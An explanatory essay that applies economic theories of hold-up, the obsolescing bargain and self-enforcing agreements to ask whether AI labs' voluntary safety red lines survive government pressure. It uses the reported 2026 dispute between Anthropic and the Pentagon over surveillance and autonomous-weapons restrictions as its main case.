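# Do Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Survive Government Pressure to Renegotiate?

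## Safety red lines, government contracts and the hold-up problem

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's promise to restrict what it builds, or how others use its technology, where no law requires the restriction. The promises that matter most come from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some binding laws exist, such as the European Union's AI Act, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still treats the labs' own commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems.

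A government that buys an AI model may want to use it in ways the lab has ruled out. In 2026 this led to an open dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). The same underlying problem occurs in mining, oil and power, where states have long asked companies to change agreed terms after the companies have made investments they can't recover. Economists and political scientists have a theory of why this happens, and much of it, though not all, applies to AI labs.

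### Three kinds of commitment

Some commitments limit what a customer may do. A red line is a use that a company says it will not permit for any customer. Companies usually write their red lines into a usage policy, the contract terms restricting how customers may use a model. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic forbids customers to develop software for weapons targeting, mount weapons on drones, or track people without their consent. It lists "battlefield management" among the forbidden kinds of tracking.

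Anthropic's Usage Policy binds a government customer only through a contract. Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft require them to follow the policy when using the service. The policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with some government customers that tailor the restrictions to their mission and legal authority, provided Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic was making such exceptions when Claude 3 was its current model. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes one that allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, while the bans on weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. So the limits on government use are negotiated from the start, and each agency is bound by whatever remains of the general policy after the exceptions in its contract.

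Other commitments concern the lab's own conduct. In a safety framework, a lab names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Some labs go further with a pause pledge, in which the lab promises to stop developing or releasing a model that it cannot make safe enough. These promises don't involve a customer, so a lab could keep or break them without ever selling anything to a government.

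Labs also make pledges to governments at international summits. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text describes the commitments as voluntary and allows each company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. Labs have promised less at later summits. In February 2026, leading labs endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted among the summit's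 few tangible results. TIME reported that these commitments emphasized sharing data about how people use AI and did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on AI's risks.

Of these commitments, only the limits on use depend on a government contract. A government cannot reopen a safety framework or a summit pledge by renegotiating a purchase, because it bought nothing under either. It can put pressure on them in other ways, and labs can revise them unprompted. The commitments are not fully separate, because a lab can tie one to another. Anthropic's early intelligence exceptions, for example, applied only to models that its safety framework placed at AI Safety Level 2, so the framework limited what the contracts could cover.

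### Hold-up

Economists call it "hold-up" when one party to a deal has made an investment that is worth much less outside the deal, and the other party uses this to demand better terms. *The holdup game* (2020) credits Victor Goldberg with reviving the term in 1976, though economists now usually cite *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). In the 1978 paper's example, a publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press, which just covers the owner's costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best publisher would pay only $3,500. The first publisher can therefore push the rate down almost to $3,500 before the owner has any reason to take the press elsewhere, so the owner could lose nearly $2,000 a day. The owner could lose more if there were no other publisher nearby.

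An AI lab can be in a worse position than the press owner. Suppose a lab spends 100 to install its model on a classified network. The money goes to cleared staff, approved facilities and software fitted to systems that nobody else runs, none of which is worth anything to another customer. The state has agreed to pay 140 when the work is finished. If running the system costs nothing, the lab expects a profit of 40. Once the lab has spent the 100, the state offers 30 instead. The lab loses 70 if it accepts and 100 if it walks away, so it does better to accept, and the same would be true if the state offered only 1.

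The state presumably wants the system too, so it is unlikely to offer 1, and the two sides would bargain. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, notes that theorists often assume the stronger party captures half of the exposed amount. Here that means the lab receives 70 instead of 140 and loses 30 on the deal. A lab that expects this will not build the system, although both sides would have been content with the original price. This underinvestment is the main concern in most of the economic literature.

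Now suppose the state renegotiates the permitted uses instead of the price. It will still pay the full 140, but only if the lab drops its red line and accepts an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the state use the model for anything the law allows. Say the lab regards the newly permitted use as a harm it would pay 90 to avoid. Before spending anything, the lab would have rejected these terms, because the profit of 40 is less than the harm of 90. Once it has spent the 100, it signs, because signing leaves it 50 down (the profit of 40 less the harm of 90) and refusing leaves it 100 down.

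The same thing happens to any red line that the lab values at between 40 and 140. If the lab valued it at less than 40, it would have sold the use at the outset, and if it values it at more than 140, it will take the loss and leave. Within that range, the lab sincerely insists on the red line when it signs and gives it up later, even though it still thinks the use is just as bad. The range narrows if the lab has another customer for the installation. If that customer would pay 60, refusing would leave the lab only 40 down, and the top of the range would fall from 140 to 80. If the state pays the 100 in advance, the range disappears, because the lab then risks only the original profit.

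Something similar happened to Anthropic. Its contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Washington Times (2026) reported that around September 2025 the Pentagon began asking the company to drop those terms and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic may or may not have sunk enough into the relationship to resemble the lab in the example. A company can offer its model to other customers the next day, but it can't reuse the work of fitting that model to a classified network as quickly.

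On Klein's account, a hold-up requires only a contract that fails to cover some unanticipated change and a party whose reputation is not valuable enough to stop it from taking advantage. It doesn't require deceit, and Klein regrets that the term suggests robbery. A government's demand is a hold-up in this sense if its leverage comes from what the supplier has already committed, even if the government sincerely believes that a use is lawful and necessary and that the supplier has no business forbidding it. A hold-up by a government is called a sovereign hold-up.

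The supplier can also have the leverage. Klein's main case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. To protect Fisher's investment in new plants, General Motors promised in 1919 to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a margin. In 1922 it wanted Fisher to build plants next to its own assembly lines. Fisher resisted, General Motors could not switch suppliers, and Fisher agreed only once General Motors had put up half the capital. Economists still dispute the facts of the case, but the logic does not depend on them. A clause meant to protect one party can give it leverage over the other. A military that plans around one lab's model has reason to worry that the lab could refuse it at a bad moment, and this makes some of the Pentagon's objections to Anthropic's terms easier to understand.

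### The obsolescing bargain and credible commitment

Klein and his co-authors saw in 1978 that their argument applied to states, calling its relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious" in a footnote. Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies at Harvard, had already described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), where he introduced the obsolescing bargain to explain natural-resource investment (Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). The idea is that an investor's bargaining power over a host state falls once the investment is sunk.

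Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how a host state gains bargaining power over a mining company. Before it invests, the company can choose among several countries and has skills that the state lacks, so it obtains generous terms. Then it digs the mine, which it cannot move. The state learns the business, local competitors appear, and the profits going abroad begin to look excessive, especially if the mine has done better than anyone expected. The state asks for more, perhaps starting with higher taxes, and in some cases it eventually seizes the property. Researchers who looked for the same pattern in manufacturing found much weaker evidence of it.

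Vernon's thesis extends the printing-press example to a bargain that changes over time. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) formally connects the two ideas. In the model, a poor host state gains at first from letting the company keep a large share of the income from the resource, because this gives the company a reason to develop it. As the country grows richer, it needs the company less and prefers to give it a smaller share. Both sides can foresee at signing that terms that are reasonable then will later look too generous, and conflict builds up without either having acted in bad faith at the start.

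In all these stories, the investor lacks a credible commitment from the state, meaning a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian describe two deterrents to breaking a promise between private firms. A court can enforce the contract, or the injured party can take its future business away. Both are less dependable against a state, which can change the law its courts apply and may not need the injured party's business again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* applies the point to military AI, where the terms of use have "no durability beyond the next change in political winds".

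A red line involves two promises. The state promises the lab that it will respect the red line, and the lab promises the public that it won't give it up. A lab may fully mean its promise and still be unable to make it credible, if everyone can see that it would lose more by refusing the state's demands than by giving up the red line.

### Where a frontier lab differs from a mining company

Most of the historical evidence on sovereign hold-up comes from companies that extracted resources in foreign countries. Three differences limit how much of it applies to AI.

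A frontier lab usually faces its own government, whereas Vernon's companies were foreign, which made them easy political targets but also gave them another state to turn to. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, the foreign oil companies enlisted the US government and moved their rigs out of the country, and by Eden, Lenway and Schuler's account they defeated the program. A US lab in dispute with Washington has no comparable patron, but it does have constitutional rights, domestic courts and a domestic public, which a foreign mining company may lack or distrust. Theory alone does not settle whether these advantages outweigh the lack of a patron. By his last book on the subject, in 1998, Vernon expected more friction between companies and their home governments. When a US lab sells to Britain or Japan, it is a foreign company too, and the difference disappears.

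The government is the lab's customer as well as its lawmaker. The host state of a copper mine taxes and regulates it, but most of the copper goes to buyers abroad. A government that buys AI can stop buying, like any dissatisfied customer, but it also has powers that no ordinary customer has. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms or face contract cancellation, compulsion under the Defense Production Act, or designation as a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government then made the designation, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and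 barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The same government regulates the lab's sales to everyone else. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a new model to the public, the government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) relies on Anthropic's own statement because the government did not publish the directive. The order concerned foreign access, not the terms of a military contract, so it is not itself a hold-up. But it suggests what a lab has to consider when it refuses its largest potential customer.

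Suppose, in the same example, that the state can use these powers to cost the lab another 300 in business with other customers. If the lab refuses, it now ends up with a loss of 400, and it will give up any red line it values at less than 440. Because the 300 is not a sunk investment in the deployment, a lab that had spent nothing on classified work could still lose it, and paying the lab in advance, which removed the problem in the simple case, would not help.

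Finally, money cannot undo the breach of a red line the way it can compensate a company for a lost mine. Compensation for mines has been uneven. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the US company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment and its rival Anaconda recovered nothing, but full payment would have covered either company's loss. If a government uses a model for surveillance that the contract forbade, most of the harm falls on the people it watched, who are not parties to the contract. The lab might struggle to show that it had lost any money.

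Even if a lab wins in court and keeps its red line in every contract it signs, the government can still buy AI for the forbidden use from a competitor. When Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in March 2026, she wrote that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or stop it from moving to other AI providers (quoted in CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*).

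## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most reliable account of the dispute is the list of undisputed facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in August 2026, when it ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. "Undisputed" means only that the government did not contest the facts in that case. Several rest on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government had the chance to rebut but did not.

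### From first use to "all lawful uses"

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

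For a long time the Pentagon seemed content with this. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company to build AI into the department's work. A month later Anthropic agreed with the government's central purchasing agency to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

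In August 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work and began reading the contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. In an interview that The Republic carried, he said he found the terms too restrictive. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

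Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over those two bans by email from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, and exchanged draft contract language. The court described the emails as consistently respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because anything Michael conceded to Anthropic would have been an exception to a department-wide rule. The argument also became public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies in a January essay, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

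### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

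If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in her ruling, it is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger to national security with calling it essential.

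Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The company was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

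The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The court did not describe the wording that brought them close, so it is unclear which side had moved. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei said publicly that the two sides were still talking. Michael replied on social media that there were "no active" negotiations, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

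### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. In a podcast interview, Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane. He also said he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts, including bans on using AI for battlefield management and for defense against missiles. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes the interview.

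He also had a practical objection. In the interview that The Republic carried, he said he had put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, and Anthropic had offered an exception for each. He concluded that exceptions could not work because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. Economists would call this an incomplete contract. Someone has to decide the cases that nobody foresaw, and both Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted to make those decisions.

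Michael's most damaging claim is that when he described a missile that left two minutes to respond, Anthropic's representatives told him to call them. In a court declaration, he dated this to a meeting on December 4, 2025, and said the Pentagon would have had to seek authorization in real time. He says Anthropic has denied this. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's version is right, it would be a serious flaw in how Anthropic proposed to handle such cases, whatever one thinks of the red lines, because a supplier that grants exceptions in the middle of an attack has enormous leverage, even if it never intends to use it.

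His examples are weaker arguments against the two bans that Anthropic kept. Defending a base against drones is not mass surveillance of Americans, and whether it counts as lethal autonomous warfare depends on how a contract defines the term. The examples mostly apply to the older, longer list of bans, which Anthropic had largely agreed to drop. His point about unforeseen uses also applies to a short list, but a short list prohibits fewer of them.

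In the March 2 memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it believed its red lines had been crossed. The government later backed away from much of this argument because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on such access. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold critical technology or set conditions on it is an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

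### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defended its two bans on different grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This argument applied only to the models of the time, so the ban would need another justification if a later model became reliable enough. In a January 15 email, Amodei said the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

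Better models would not remove the objection to surveillance, and might well strengthen it. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If existing law is inadequate, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent the harm Anthropic had in mind, so Anthropic could believe the Pentagon's promise and still refuse.

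Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Outsiders can't test this statement about the company's identity as they might test a claim about reliability, but it helps explain why Anthropic gave up so much of its policy and then stopped making concessions.

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon decides how to fight, so they were closer on principle than their public statements suggested. They disagreed about whether declining to sell a product for a particular use interferes with that decision. Hegseth thought it did, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Anthropic saw its limits as defining what it was selling, which the Pentagon could decline to buy.

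### The Maduro operation

Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic's leadership of questioning the use of its technology during active military operations. The court called this the "Operation Incident" and did not name the operation. Press reports connected the complaint to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The evidence for Michael's claim is thin. He later said he was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The government's records don't show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it. The government also did not dispute that Amodei had told the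 Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

The Pentagon could still have found the comment alarming. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael has described a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access. A customer with several suppliers can ignore an awkward question from one of them, but Michael said in the podcast interview that the Pentagon was then "single-threaded" on one vendor and that he needed time to bring in others.

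### Relations since March 2026

After Judge Lin blocked the measures in late March, the government dealt with Anthropic as both an adversary and a supplier. On April 7 the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". News reports cited in the court's ruling indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

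On May 1, Michael called Mythos important to national security but said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described other agencies clamoring for the new tools while the White House stayed silent about whether they could use them.

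Later that month the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth used the occasion to boast that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". By October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defense contractor Palantir, was saying that the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026).

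The lawsuits have not settled the dispute. Anthropic won in Judge Lin's court in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on that request by November 20, when Morse (2026) discussed its prospects in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

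### Was it a hold-up?

Some of the Pentagon's conduct fits the definition of sovereign hold-up well. It demanded different terms only a few months into a two-year agreement with Anthropic, which had by then spent years obtaining clearances and adapting its models for this customer. The Pentagon wanted every restriction on Claude removed, and Michael has said that he set out to change the contracts he had inherited. These facts weaken the objection that the demand arose in talks about a new deployment and that a buyer can ask for whatever it likes in a new purchase.

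Hegseth's threats also relied on powers that no ordinary customer has, and Judge Lin classified the measures as an exercise of sovereign rather than contractual power. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told the New York Times that the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract.

Other parts of the dispute don't fit the description of a hold-up. A customer may change its mind about what it wants to buy, and nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor. If the Pentagon had cancelled in January, Anthropic would have lost a contract and some of the value of its preparations, but few people would have called that a hold-up. Amodei's offers to help with the move to another vendor also suggest that the company was willing to walk away and that its sunk investment gave the Pentagon little leverage over it.

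The Pentagon's leverage came mostly from the threat to the rest of Anthropic's business. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned under the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic had reasons to make the estimate large, but the gap would still be wide if the company had exaggerated a good deal. This is closer to coercion by a regulator than to the printing-press case. It counts as sovereign hold-up only if the investments at stake include the whole business Anthropic had built under US jurisdiction, not just its work for the Pentagon. That reading is defensible because Anthropic could not easily move that business, but it stretches the theory.

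A threat works as a bargaining tool only if accepting the terms removes it. On February 24, Hegseth appeared to offer to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the terms. In court, however, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing on February 27. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism while Michael continued to negotiate separately, and that the likely audience for the punishment was other AI companies and defense contractors. The government maintained that it would have reached the same judgment about the risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. On either account, the government's actions after the deadline were no longer simply an attempt to get Anthropic to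 sign.

Anthropic kept its last two red lines despite the threats. But it had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, apparently in ordinary bargaining before Hegseth made any threats. An assessment of whether the company's commitments survived government pressure should include those concessions.

The Pentagon, too, feared that a supplier would exploit its dependence. Hegseth wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. Anthropic defended two limits that had been in force since 2024 and offered to drop others. It also volunteered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude, rather than using the Pentagon's reliance on it to ask for more.

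## Estimating which side depends more on the other

Whether a red line holds depends partly on how much each side would lose if they stopped dealing with each other. An assessor can roughly estimate this before a dispute begins. The most useful starting point is economic theory about countries where no court can enforce a contract against the state.

### Why a state might keep its word

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, ask what stops a host state from seizing everything a foreign company produces. They answer that the company won't invest there again if it does. This deters the state only if there is always some future business to lose. If both sides knew which year would be the last, the state would seize that year's output, so the company wouldn't invest that year. The state would then have nothing to lose by seizing the output of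 the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. They therefore assume a relationship with no fixed end.

In each period, the company first decides how much to invest. Luck, such as the price of the product, then determines the output. Finally, the state either takes its agreed share or confiscates the lot, and if it confiscates, the company never returns. Call the state's agreed share t, the whole output r, and the value of everything the state expects from the next period onwards W. The weight that the state puts on the next period compared with this one is d, a number between 0 and 1. The state keeps the agreement if

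t + dW ≥ r.

The company must also expect to at least break even by continuing, or it will leave. If both conditions hold, economists call the deal a self-enforcing agreement. Both sides keep it without a court because continuing is worth more to each of them than breaking it.

In one of Thomas and Worrall's examples, the most profitable investment is 1. Half the time it produces 4 and half the time nothing, so the average output is 2 and the average profit is 1. The company can offer the state at most the entire profit, paid as 2 in good periods and nothing in bad ones. If the state instead seizes all 4 in a good period, it gains an extra 2 once but loses an average of 1 in every later period. That loss deters the state only if it values income next period at least 2/3 as much as income now. A less patient state would seize the output even if the company had promised it all the profit, so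 the company can protect itself only by investing less, which leaves less to seize.

### Why investment starts small

Even with a patient state, the company does best to start with a small investment. It delays paying the state to keep as much profit as it can. Early on, those payments are too distant to do much to deter the state from a breach, so the company can safely invest only a little. As the payments get closer, the state has more to lose from a breach, and the company can invest more.

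With d at 7/8 in the same example, Thomas and Worrall's formulas give a first investment of about 26% of the most profitable level. Investment rises to 43% after one good period, 70% after a second and 100% after a third, and it doesn't change after a bad period, when there is no output to seize. The state receives nothing until the third good period, when it gets a small first payment. In every later good period it takes about 0.89 of the 4 produced, and the company's average profit is lower than in the early periods. This looks like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but here both sides planned the shift from the start, and the promise of it keeps the state from seizing output.

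Some companies have invested in stages for this reason. Thomas and Worrall cite the Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada, which Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced its National Energy Program. When the company resumed the project, it split the investment into six stages. They also quote a study of chemical companies that invested in stages to have "something new to offer when host authorities pressed in".

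A lab could start with one modest deployment and expand only while the government respects the terms, which would give the government a reason to keep respecting them. Anthropic's work for the Pentagon grew in steps, and the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" during talks about a further step, deployment on GenAI.mil. The prospect of expansion would have restrained the Pentagon only if it had nobody else to expand with.

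### A condition simple enough to use

For a rough estimate, the theory reduces to three numbers. G is what the state gains, once, by going back on its word. V is what the relationship is worth to the state in each period, over and above its next-best alternative. The weight on the next period is still d. A breach costs the state dV next period, d²V in the period after, and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). The state therefore keeps its word if

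G ≤ dV/(1 − d).

Suppose G is 60 and V is 10. Then d/(1 − d) must be at least 6, so d must be at least 0.857. If a rival supplier then offers something nearly as good and V falls to 2, d/(1 − d) must be at least 30, so d must be at least 0.968. The state must be far more patient to keep the same promise, even though G has not changed.

If each period is a year, 0.857 is a demanding threshold for d, which reflects both patience and the chance that the decision-makers will still be around to face the consequences. Officials who discount the future by 5% a year and see a 15% chance each year of leaving office have a d of about 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85). They would break the promise even without a rival supplier. With the rival, they would keep it only if impatience and turnover together led them to discount the future by no more than about 3% a year.

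The condition is also optimistic in assuming that the company leaves for good, because both sides usually have something to gain from making up after a quarrel. In Thomas and Worrall's simplest example, if the two can renegotiate after a breach, the state needs a d of about 0.71, instead of 0.5, before the company can safely invest the full amount. Anthropic offered national security customers free help with Mythos about six weeks after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a government that expects this kind of help has less to fear from a breach.

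The state may also keep using what the company leaves behind, which adds to G. Thomas and Worrall make this adjustment for factories and equipment, and note that the gain is smaller if the state can't run them without the company's expertise. An AI model the lab has installed on a government network keeps working for a while but soon falls behind unless the lab updates it.

The most important assumption is that the lab will leave rather than give in. If it gives in and stays, the state gets the forbidden use in every period and loses nothing, so no amount of patience protects the red line. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the lab can withstand the losses from leaving.

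### What happened to manufacturers

Economists have tested these ideas mostly by looking at who owns foreign subsidiaries. Many developing countries pressed multinationals to share ownership with local partners, so a company that kept a large share had presumably bargained well. Fagre and Wells used this measure in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982) and found that companies tended to keep larger shares if they had more advanced technology and smaller shares if they faced more competitors.

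Some companies want local partners, though, and some governments don't care who owns the subsidiaries. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) describes how Fagre and Wells corrected for both. They compared each company's ownership share with its average in Europe, where governments rarely restricted ownership, and with the average for all US subsidiaries in the same country.

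Kobrin's study covered 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He surveyed large companies with at least a fifth of their sales abroad, and left out mining and oil. Because no company can own more than 100% of a subsidiary, one with more than enough bargaining power to get full ownership looks the same in the data as one with just enough. Kobrin allowed for this by using Tobit regression, which a forecaster might also use to estimate demand for a stadium that keeps selling out.

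He found that bargaining power explained the outcomes, but that manufacturers' bargains did not erode the way mining companies' had. Power could shift to the host state if the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global network. If the technology kept changing, the bargain eroded very slowly, and the company might even gain power over time.

The result has limits. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, although Kobrin checked for this and his main findings held. Some food and consumer goods companies had probably arrived before the ownership rules, so their large shares may reflect timing more than bargaining. Ownership is also very different from a restriction on how a government may use a product, and a company that keeps 100% of its subsidiary may still have conceded everything else.

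*Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) reviews several other studies that point in a similar direction. Vachani studied the Indian government's nationalizations of foreign subsidiaries between 1973 and 1985 and found some support for Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but companies with more advanced technology and larger investments protected their bargains better. Bennett and Sharpe found that Mexico had its greatest power over foreign carmakers before they arrived. By 2002, many scholars of international business thought Vernon's theory was no longer useful because so few bargains had obsolesced.

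Eden and Molot disagreed, partly because most of this work looked at one company and one state, while they asked what happens when rivals arrive. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the Canadian car industry since the 1920s and had a favorable arrangement with the government. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built plants in Canada in the mid-1980s, the government had a second set of companies to bargain with.

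A frontier lab resembles Kobrin's high-technology manufacturers in that it has a new product to offer every few months, so a government that breaks with it gives up the next model as well as the current one. For example, other agencies wanted Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. But the lab's rivals also release new models every few months, and if one of those is nearly as good on the government's tasks, V is small however fast the technology advances.

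### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February 2026, the Pentagon had several possible suppliers but was using only one for its most sensitive work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Claude had been the first model of its kind on classified networks. Michael later called this reliance on one model a mistake.

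OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the designation, but the Pentagon still needed Claude, because a rival's model is not much help until it is installed. In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the department as still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

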